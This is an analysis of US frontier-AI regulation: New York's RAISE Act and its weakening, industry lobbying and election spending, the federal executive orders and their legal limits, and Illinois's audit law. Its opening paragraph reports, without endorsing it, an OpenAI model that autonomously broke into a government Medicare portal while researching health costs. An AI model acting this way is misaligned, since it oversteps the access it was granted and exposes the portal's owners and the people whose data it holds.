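OpenAI's Medicare breach shows the difference between the June bill and the amended act. The June bill listed a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as one kind of incident, and a model that breaks into a government portal while researching health costs fits that description. OpenAI could have argued that reading aggregate statistics was no evidence of a risk of mass casualties. If it had lost that argument, and had found the breach on August 15, it would have had to report it to New York by August 18. The amended act uses California's definitions, under which the breach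 probably doesn't count as an incident.

New York would have had the rule in force by then, because the June bill was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. The amendment moved that date to 2027. The legislature finished passing the amendment on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so on a literal reading the stronger June version was in effect for eight days.

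The new office is the main thing New York has that California lacks. Large frontier developers must register with it every two years, name their major owners and share its running costs. The office will publish the names of registered companies, so outsiders can see which companies accept that the law covers them. It can also write rules, and may consider requiring further reports or disclosures. It can't change the compute and revenue limits, which are in the statute.

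### Who asked for the cuts

The legislature itself removed the audits and the whistleblower protections in the week before it voted. CSIS attributes the loss of the audits to "fierce opposition". CCIA, a computer industry association whose members include Google and Meta, argued against compulsory audits in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025). It said they would add inflexible costs without making models safer, and pointed out that even the EU's code of practice lets developers assess themselves in some cases. It is less clear who wanted the whistleblower protections removed. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* calls what remained "primarily a transparency bill", although the bill still banned unsafe releases.

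The second round took place in private. A New York governor can wait until the end of the year to decide on a bill, and can sign it on the condition that the legislature amends it later. The legislature sent RAISE to Hochul on December 9, and she replied the same day with a rewrite that followed SB 53 almost word for word. The rewrite capped the penalty at $1 million for any violation, The American Prospect reported. She and the sponsors had ten days to agree.

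According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the governor at first treated her text as a best offer. The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, the duty to report an incident that a company reasonably believes has happened, a requirement that safety frameworks be detailed, and the new office. The higher penalty for repeat violations must also have come from these talks, since Hochul's draft lacked it. The sponsors lost the cost test and the ban on unsafe releases. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on copying California and that the sponsors had failed to persuade it otherwise.

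Hochul's stated reason, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of the ban, because the bill never said when a risk became unreasonable. CCIA had made the same complaint about the bill's demand for "appropriate safeguards". But a lack of specificity doesn't explain why the penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million, or why a test based on revenue replaced one based on computing costs, since the original terms were about as specific as the new ones.

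### The lobbying campaign

The most visible opponent was the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs. Transformer found state records of the network's lobbying contracts, worth more than $250,000, including one for "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting local people to campaign through petitions and social media. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills. Google showed the network's ads on RAISE more than six million times for almost $60,000. In some ads, the network warned that overregulation could destroy thousands of technology jobs in New York, though the bill would have applied to almost no startups.

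NetChoice, which had signed the letter against SB 1047, also pressed Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). CCIA and the Chamber of Progress asked for a veto. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) found that a group of technology companies and universities had spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on ads that may have reached more than two million people. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE.

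CCIA overstated its case when it claimed that the bill would hold developers liable for what other people did with their models. The bill counted a harm caused by someone else only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it. It also gave victims no new right to sue.

Hochul was raising money for her 2026 re-election at the time. Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, the city's technology trade group, helped her raise it. Bores also co-hosted a fundraiser for her in October, which brought in nearly $250,000. Donors on both sides evidently thought money would at least get her to listen to them.

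None of these records proves what persuaded the governor. Gounardes says he "felt a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, but Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* reports that Hochul's rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group had preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's. Pleasing that group alone would not have required copying California so closely. Hochul also had a simpler reason to copy SB 53, which was a finished text that another Democratic governor had signed and the big developers were preparing to follow. She presented her law as a "unified benchmark" for the two states.

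Fear of federal action is a weaker explanation for Hochul's rewrite. She sent it two days before President Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws, and she signed RAISE despite the order. But Trump had been calling for a single federal standard since November, so she may have expected the order.

### Why some developers accept a light law

Anthropic and OpenAI, which both train frontier models, supported RAISE after Hochul's changes and called for federal legislation, as *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had criticized the bill in June 2025. He called some of its definitions overly broad or unclear and said that it "represents a real risk to smaller companies", as quoted in Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act*. According to Dazed, he also objected that a company would have no chance to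 correct a deficient safety plan before it faced penalties.

Their support is easy to understand, because the final law burdens a developer like Alder much less than the June bill would have. Alder already publishes a safety framework for California. It can publish the same one in New York, and a report filed within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. New York's final law adds a registration, a fee and some extra paperwork. Under the June bill, a New York court could have decided that one of Alder's models was too dangerous to release. Few developers would withhold a model from New York alone, so that decision could have held up the release everywhere.

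Large developers object to a patchwork of differing state laws, but they can accept laws in several states if the requirements are much the same. A light law that many states copy also helps them in Congress, where it can serve as the model for a national standard. Bores saw this danger, and told City & State New York that his deal had proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to what some in the industry had been claiming.

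Andreessen Horowitz is an investor that trains no frontier models, so RAISE would have placed no obligations on it, yet it fought the bill harder than most of the companies the bill covered. Anjney Midha, one of its partners, called it a "stupid, stupid state-level AI bill" that would hurt the United States against its adversaries. The firm's opposition makes more sense as resistance to state AI regulation in general than as a response to this bill's direct effect on the firm.

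### The Bores race and the midterms

In 2025, opponents of state regulation set up Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its donors, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, pledged more than $100 million. In December, while Hochul was deciding on RAISE, the group said in an ad that the act "creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules", according to WRVO (2025). The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead.

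Bores was Leading the Future's first prominent target. He was running in the June 23, 2026, Democratic primary for a Manhattan House seat. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, that the group had spent $7.6 million against him through a subsidiary by June 17. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support him, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million. With Larsen's pledge, Bores's side had nearly twice as much money as Leading the Future had spent, although Bores had presented himself as the underdog.

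Bores warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI. They may have, but legislators could also see from the spending on his side that a sponsor of AI safety laws could expect rich allies. The primary was a poor test of voters' views on AI because the field was crowded and one side's ads largely countered the other's.

The November elections went badly for the industry's committees. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $250 million in spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs, nearly three-quarters of it in competitive races. Their side lost nine of the twelve such races called by the next morning, and they had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, points out that they also backed many candidates in safe seats, which gave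 them a long list of victories that their money had not brought about. White's totals don't separate the two industries. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the AI committees lost their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina, and that most of the Republicans they backed also lost. Public First, a group that supports AI regulation, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign.

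Public First had an interest in saying so. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost regardless of who paid for their ads. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) finds that anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races, but voters who object to a nearby data center don't necessarily want safety frameworks. The results do show that AI money could not reliably win competitive races. The committees seem to have sensed trouble before the vote, because *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics in October as they faced a bipartisan backlash.

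These defeats came too late to affect RAISE. When Hochul and the sponsors negotiated in December 2025, Leading the Future had its $100 million and had not yet been defeated, so legislators had to guess what such a group could do to them. Legislators negotiating frontier laws in 2027 will have some evidence, and may be harder to frighten.

Meta, by contrast, has put $65 million into two super PACs that focus mostly on California candidates, according to San Francisco Public Press, citing Politico. State legislators are a sensible target for a company worried mainly about state law, and their races usually cost much less than races for Congress.

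### Why a law passed at all

Olson's theory, that small groups with much at stake organize more easily than large ones, predicts weak frontier laws. Suppose a strict law would cost each of five developers $10 million a year and would be worth $5 a year to each of New York's 20 million residents. The law would be worth passing, because residents would gain $100 million a year and the companies would lose $50 million. But each company has a reason to spend millions fighting it, while no resident will travel to Albany to support it for the sake of $5.

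The theory fits what happened to RAISE's contents, but it does not explain why New York has a frontier law at all, when the companies it binds are among the richest in the world. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that such laws, with concentrated costs and widespread benefits, pass when a skilled politician takes up the cause, often after a scandal or with the help of sympathetic groups. Bores, who has a master's degree in machine learning and used to work for the software company Palantir, fits this description well. He sent drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill, and some gave detailed comments.

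The regulated companies were also divided. In Olson's theory, a small group is powerful because its members want the same thing, but by 2026 Anthropic was helping to pay for Bores's defense while OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the campaign against him. The final law also burdened the companies so little that it was hardly worth an all-out fight. The concessions that weakened the law may also explain why it passed, since the sponsors got it signed by giving up the provisions the companies minded most.

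A poll found that 84 percent of New Yorkers backed RAISE, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received about it were in favor. Supporters included labor groups, startups and Geoffrey Hinton. But the poll doesn't show which version people wanted. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, and someone who wants AI companies to have safety plans could be content with either the June text or Hochul's. Such broad support makes a veto awkward for a governor, but it gives her little reason to keep a release ban or a $30 million penalty.

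Money from safety advocates has partly made up for the public's lack of organization, but it is biased too. Anthropic competes with the companies whose executives and investors fund the other side, and a law that requires everyone to follow its existing practices costs it less than it costs a less careful rival. That does not make the law bad, but it means that neither side's spending is a reliable guide to the public interest.

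### Do the incumbents want to shut out rivals?

Critics of AI regulation often say that the leading companies want rules in order to keep competitors out. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries commonly acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance by making it costly for new firms to enter.

The history of RAISE gives this charge little support. An incumbent who wanted to burden newcomers should have preferred the June bill, which would have given Birch all of Alder's duties. Clark complained about that effect on smaller companies, and Anthropic supported the law after the revenue test had removed most of the burden on them. Andreessen Horowitz, which says it speaks for startups, opposed the bill, but the final law exempts nearly all startups. CCIA objected that both states "inappropriately focus on large developers" and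 ignore the risks of smaller ones' models. Acting on that objection would have raised costs for new entrants.

It is more convincing to make the milder charge that the companies have had great influence over what the rules require, even if they have not used them against rivals. San Francisco Public Press calculates that the parts of New York's amendment taken from SB 53 match California's text by about 95 percent, and SB 53 largely codifies what the leading developers said they were already doing. A regulator that starts from the industry's own practices will find it hard to demand more than the industry has chosen to do. New York's office has the power to ask for more information, and how it uses that power after January 1 will be the first test of whether the companies can keep the law's requirements this light.

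## The December 2025 executive order and its legal limits

On December 11, 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Congress had twice declined that year to override state AI laws, so he told federal agencies to use their existing powers against those laws. In the order, he objected to a patchwork of fifty state regimes and singled out Colorado's AI Act as a law that might force models to give false answers.

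Bullock (2025) points out in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that an executive order cannot override state law by itself, and that the president did not claim to be doing so. When SB 53 took effect three weeks later, Alder, the invented developer with $20 billion in revenue, had the same obligations under the law as it would have had without the order. To displace a state law, the administration still needed a court ruling, an agency acting under authority from Congress, or a new statute.

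| Tool | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; the department has backed xAI's suits against Colorado and Minnesota |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | Missed the deadline; still unpublished in June |
| Broadband money withheld from states on the list | March 11 | Missed the deadline; states were still waiting for spending rules in late September |
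| FCC proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Not due until Commerce publishes its list |
| FTC statement on state laws that alter AI outputs | March 11 | Proposed July 1; not final in late November |
| Recommendations to Congress | None | Published March 20; not enacted |

### The litigation task force

The Justice Department created the task force in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a day before the order's deadline. Under the order, the task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful.

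JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a slow process in which Commerce identifies a law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. In April, the department joined xAI's case against Colorado without waiting for Commerce to identify the law. It still needs a court injunction to block a state law, and neither the Colorado case nor the Minnesota case has produced a ruling that a state AI law is unconstitutional.

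Bullock doubted from the start that the argument that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws would succeed, because so few federal regulations cover AI. He added that any company with a good preemption claim could already have sued on its own, and he knew of none that had. xAI sued Colorado four months later on four grounds, none of which was preemption.

### The Commerce list and the broadband money

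The order required the Commerce Department to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. The administration believes Colorado's Act belongs in the first category. A frontier law could fall only into the second.

The White House seems to have hesitated over frontier laws. A draft leaked in November criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation, but the signed order mentions neither. Because of this change, Bullock lowered his estimate of the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable."

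Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported in April that Commerce had missed its deadline, partly because it was hard to write novel policies that would survive in court. The list was still unpublished in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors limited regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a November 29 account of the year's federal moves, does not mention a list. Without one, the government has not defined which states its threat to withhold money covers.

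The money comes from the federal broadband program that Senator Cruz had tried to use in the moratorium fight. About $21 billion will be left after states pay to build networks. The order makes states with listed laws ineligible for this remainder "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". An even split among the 56 states and territories in the program would give each about $375 million.

The Supreme Court set out the test for conditions on federal money in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had withheld 5 percent of federal highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court upheld this, but said that a condition must be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, must relate to the purpose of the spending, as the drinking age did to highway safety, and must not amount to compulsion.

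The broadband condition is weak on clarity because the federal government allocated the money in June 2023, two and a half years before it attached a condition about AI. The condition is hardly stronger on relatedness. The administration contends that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband construction and the growth of applications that depend on fast networks. Bullock finds this argument hard to take seriously because a rule requiring an AI developer to publish its safety practices does not affect an internet provider's ability to lay cable.

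It would be harder for the states to prove compulsion. In *Dole*, the threatened loss was less than half of 1 percent of South Dakota's budget. In 2012 the Court found compulsion when Congress threatened to withhold all of states' Medicaid money, which was more than 10 percent of a typical state's budget. A one-time loss of $375 million would be 1.25 percent of the annual budget of a state that spends $30 billion a year.

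The states also have the more basic argument that Congress itself set the condition in *Dole*, whereas it gave each state a share of the broadband money by formula and did not mention AI. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down a similar Department of Transportation requirement that states help enforce immigration law in return for transportation grants. The court held that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

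The government's best defense is procedural. The broadband statute exempts the agency's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which states usually rely on to challenge arbitrary decisions. It also bars courts from overturning those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to persuade a court that these limits do not protect an agency that acts outside the statute, and Bullock calls that exception narrow. So the states have the better case on the substance but might never get a court to decide it. Even a state that expected to win might give up its AI bill to avoid years without the money.

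The administration has not yet tested this. In March, Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, had postponed its decision on which states might be ineligible. Four days later, the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) told the agency that Congress had given states flexibility over the money and that NTIA could not take it away. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already told senators in February that states would keep the funds, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. The article adds that nobody knew how his department would apply the condition on AI laws.

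A September notice let states spend some of the remaining BEAD money on connecting more locations, but StateScoop reported that it left other uses to separate guidance. NTIA said that guidance would not come soon (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*), and by the end of the month senators were pressing the agency for it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

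The order also told every federal agency to consider attaching similar conditions to its discretionary grants, which it has some freedom to award or refuse, but set no deadline for doing so. A state that already had an offending law could keep its grant by promising not to enforce the law while it received the money. These grants involve much larger sums, since the federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year and more than a quarter of that is discretionary. But each grant has its own statute, so courts could uphold the conditions on one grant and strike them down on another.

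### Can the FCC or the FTC override state law?

The order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This tool targets SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are mainly reporting and disclosure laws, more directly than the other tools do, but it has the weakest legal basis.

The main precedent is *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019). The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, and had forbidden states to write their own. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let most of the repeal stand but struck down the ban on state rules. The FCC had based the repeal on its view that it lacked the power to regulate broadband this way, and the court reasoned that an agency cannot preempt state law in an area where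 it has no authority to regulate. California later enforced its own net neutrality law.

The FCC has an even weaker claim to authority over AI, because Congress gave it power over telecommunications and an AI model is not a telecommunications service. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a committed supporter of preemption, who studied whether the FCC could preempt state AI laws and called the idea "a Quixotic exercise in futility." Recent Supreme Court decisions make the attempt harder, because judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and they expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a major new subject.

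The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least has a relevant statute, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. In July the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Under the FTC's theory, as described in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), people expect AI systems to aim for accurate answers, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers those answers toward an ideological goal. Ordinary mistakes by a model do not count as deception. If a state law required such steering, federal law would override it.

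A policy statement cannot preempt state law by itself. A court would have to find a real conflict between the state law and the ban on deception. The FTC's own theory makes such a conflict hard to show, because it allows a company to avoid liability by telling users plainly what its model is designed to do. If a company can follow the state law and disclose that it does so, it can obey both governments. The FTC could answer that changes made to a model because of state law are hard to explain to users, and that state laws encouraging such changes obstruct federal policy even if a company can obey both. Bullock could find no case in which the FTC had used its power over deception to displace a state's consumer protection or civil rights law.

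EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the FTC that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by letting a federal agency judge which AI answers are accurate enough. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no power to preempt state law.

The FTC's theory has little bearing on frontier laws. SB 53 does not require developers to change a model's answers, and it forbids them to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so it would be strange to argue that it compels them to deceive anyone.

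### The March 2026 recommendations

Only Congress can displace state AI laws wholesale, and the order told two White House advisers to draft a legislative proposal to do so. The proposal could not recommend preempting state laws on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order also allowed for other exceptions. These exceptions limited only the proposal. Bullock notes that the task force could still sue over a child safety law and agencies could still withhold grants because of one.

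The White House published its four-page recommendations on March 20. Axios described them as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan. On frontier models, the White House mainly recommended that Congress bar states from regulating how companies develop AI, arguing that development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, decide where data centers may go, and set rules for their own use of AI.

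Such a statute would remove most of SB 53, because nearly all of that law's duties concern how companies develop and test their models. It would leave a general civil rights law that covers hiring by software mostly intact. The recommendations would therefore have much the same effect on frontier laws as the moratorium would have had, though for a different reason.

They offered little in return. Newstex's *What the White House AI content licensing plan means for creators* reports that the White House opposed creating any new AI regulator and preferred to rely on existing agencies. It wanted national security agencies to consult the companies and plan for potential dangers from the most capable models. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Members of Congress have since written two more detailed bills, the Great American AI Act and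 the FRONTIER Act.

### The dormant Commerce Clause and a frontier disclosure law

Without a federal statute, opponents of SB 53 would have to rely on the Constitution itself. The task force's first listed ground is the dormant Commerce Clause, and the leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina had to rebuild their barns or lose a large market. The producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms outside its borders. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large practical effects in other states. By the same reasoning, SB 53 is not invalid merely because developers follow it nationwide.

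The producers' second argument relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats local and outside businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The producers lost five to four. The majority disagreed about why the claim failed, and the other four justices would have let it go forward. Bullock reads *Ross* as generally requiring deliberate discrimination against outsiders. This goes a little too far, because six of the nine justices still accepted that a court can weigh burdens against benefits.

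A challenger would therefore try to show that SB 53 costs a great deal and achieves little. Andreessen Horowitz has made this argument about such laws, claiming that New York's RAISE Act was unlikely to make anyone much safer. But legislators judged otherwise, and courts rarely overrule them on questions of safety. In *Pike*, by contrast, Arizona wanted cantaloupes packed within the state so that its growers would get the credit, not for safety reasons.

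The burden of SB 53 is also small. If Alder spent $5 million a year on compliance, that would be 0.025 percent of its revenue. A judge would find it hard to call that excessive, because Anthropic supported the law and OpenAI has since asked the state to make it stricter. The law also doesn't favor California businesses, since many of the companies it binds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are based there.

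Challengers have a better argument against one part of the law. California's pork rule applied only to meat sold in California, but SB 53's duty to assess catastrophic risk extends to models that a developer uses only internally. A developer might train a model in Texas, use it there to write code, and never sell it to anyone. In *Ross*, the Court left open the possibility that a state goes too far when it directly regulates dealings that take place wholly elsewhere. California would reply that the developer sells other models in the state, and that a model that escaped its developer's control in Texas could do damage in Los Angeles. No court has decided a question quite like this, but even if California lost, the rest of the law would probably remain in force.

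### Does the First Amendment forbid forced disclosure?

The order's second category, unconstitutional disclosure requirements, raises a different challenge, based on the First Amendment. A law that forces a company to speak can violate that amendment. But under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

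The best precedents for a challenger come from the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2024, that court blocked a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because the law made them take positions on contested subjects. It also blocked a requirement that year that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful material. A developer could argue that SB 53 works the same way. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and the law makes a company that considers the danger imaginary publish how it assesses that danger.

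California would answer that both of those laws concerned what other people said online, and that the state was using reports to influence what speech the companies allowed. SB 53 requires disclosures about the safety of a company's own product. Alder can choose its own definition of a dangerous model and its own methods, but it must describe them truthfully. Whether it hires outside evaluators is a matter of fact. Companies in many industries must report accidents to regulators, and few people consider those reports forced opinion.

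On this reasoning, the incident reports and descriptions of company practice are fairly safe, while the published risk assessments are more exposed because they call for judgment. In an early ruling in March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend a related California law requiring AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI had challenged the law partly on free-speech grounds.

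### Did narrow scope protect Utah's bill?

Covering only a few companies does not make a law much safer in court. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts consider how heavily a law burdens interstate commerce, so they could strike down a very burdensome rule for five national companies but would uphold a trivial rule for thousands. Under the First Amendment, covering only a few companies can even count against a law. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on ink and paper partly because its exemption left only a handful of newspapers paying. A challenger could raise the same suspicion about an AI law, even though AI developers are not newspapers, and argue that the state had singled out a few speakers.

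Light duties give a law a better defense. A ban on unsafe releases, like the one in New York's original RAISE Act, could delay a model nationwide and would be much harder to justify than a duty to publish a document. Hochul replaced most of that bill with California's text, which made the law weaker but much easier to defend.

A narrow target and modest duties did not protect a Utah bill from political attacks. In early 2026 Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored the AI Transparency Act (HB 286), which would have required frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and protecting children. It would also have shielded employees who reported dangers, but it did not ban releases or require audits. The bill did not satisfy the White House, even though the president's order had named child safety as a subject that Congress should leave to the states.

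In February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it opposed the bill and believed it could not be fixed. The legislature adjourned in March without passing it.

The White House therefore objected to any state regulation of frontier developers, not only to burdensome or broad rules. This fits the recommendations it published a few weeks later. Whether the White House killed the bill is less certain, because Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and many bills run out of time. But Axios reported in April that the White House was also intervening over AI bills in other Republican-led states, in what it called an ad hoc, "whack-a-mole" approach.

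The White House can apply that kind of pressure without legal authority, as long as legislators care what the president thinks. Bullock had predicted that threats over federal money would work similarly, affecting small conservative states most while California and New York could ignore them. The same year Utah's bill failed, Illinois, where Democrats control the government, enacted a frontier law with mandatory audits. The order and the White House's lobbying may thus have affected which states have frontier laws more than what those laws contain.

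### Washington changes course in June 2026

The White House began to take more control over frontier developers while telling states to leave them alone. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On June 2, the president signed a second order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a program for testing such models before release.

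Under this order, Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The test does not depend on training compute. Cedar, the invented company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, has no obligations under SB 53, but its model could still be covered by the order if it were capable enough at hacking.

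The program is voluntary, and the order explicitly states that it does not require companies to get a license before releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that dangerous models could go unexamined if major developers chose not to take part.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department went beyond voluntary cooperation and ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for anyone who was not a US national, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models entirely, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a license for particular exports.

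The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an existing export regulation. Unlike the FCC, Commerce could point to a real grant of power from Congress, but it is doubtful that the department used that power correctly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export, since Commerce had earlier said that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. A foreigner who types a question into Claude receives an answer but never obtains the model itself.

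Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the directive before Congress. According to S&P Global, he would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the models beforehand, but said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, which he credited to CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests AI models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days and a joint review with the company.

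On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the launch. The administration approved a general release about two weeks later. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), Adam Conner argues that the program is now voluntary in name only, because every company has seen what happened to Anthropic. He allows that the action against Anthropic may have been justified, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of any right to go to court. The administration finished its rules for the program in August but did not publish them. They were still secret on October 13, when Conner listed what outsiders could not tell, including which models the rules cover, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

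The administration had kept two models off the market because it judged them dangerous, which no state frontier law now allows a state to do. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included this kind of power, and Hochul had it removed from the RAISE Act. Still, two cases are little evidence of a licensing system, and OpenAI did agree to wait.

The June actions do not preempt state law. They do strengthen OpenAI's argument against SB 1047 that frontier models are a matter of national security and that the federal government should regulate them. But courts find a conflict only where a state rule interferes with a federal one, and a voluntary program creates few federal rules. Suppose Alder gives the government 30 days with a new model and agrees to keep the hacking test results secret. When Alder later releases the model, SB 53 requires it to publish a report on the risks it found. The law's exceptions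 for national security and federal contracts let Alder keep the test results secret and still comply.

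## Illinois and California add duties for the same few companies

Illinois enacted a stricter frontier law than California's or New York's while the White House was telling states not to regulate frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Five months later, California legislators introduced bills that would go much further, but none has become law.

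### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies SB 53's compute and revenue thresholds, so it covers the three invented companies roughly as California's law does. Alder owes every duty, Birch a few, and Cedar none.

From January 1, 2027, Alder may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois until it has filed a statement naming its main owners and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is about ten minutes of Alder's revenue. Alder must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. Illinois uses California's definition of these incidents, so OpenAI's Medicare breach would probably not have counted there either.

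The duties to publish a safety framework and undergo an audit begin a year later, on January 1, 2028. A company that later becomes a large frontier developer has 90 days before the audit duty applies. If Birch's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, for example, it becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and must start hiring auditors on April 1.

### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks whether a developer has followed the law and its own framework. Suppose Alder promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, but skips the test for one model. The auditor must describe and explain any material lapse of this kind and recommend improvements. But if Alder never promised the test, the auditor has no lapse to report, however dangerous the model is.

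An audit against a minimum safety standard would close that gap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that a federal law should let agencies set such standards and hold companies to them. Illinois did not give its agency that power. But the auditor must assess Alder's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, so a company with an impressive published framework could still do badly on that part of the audit.

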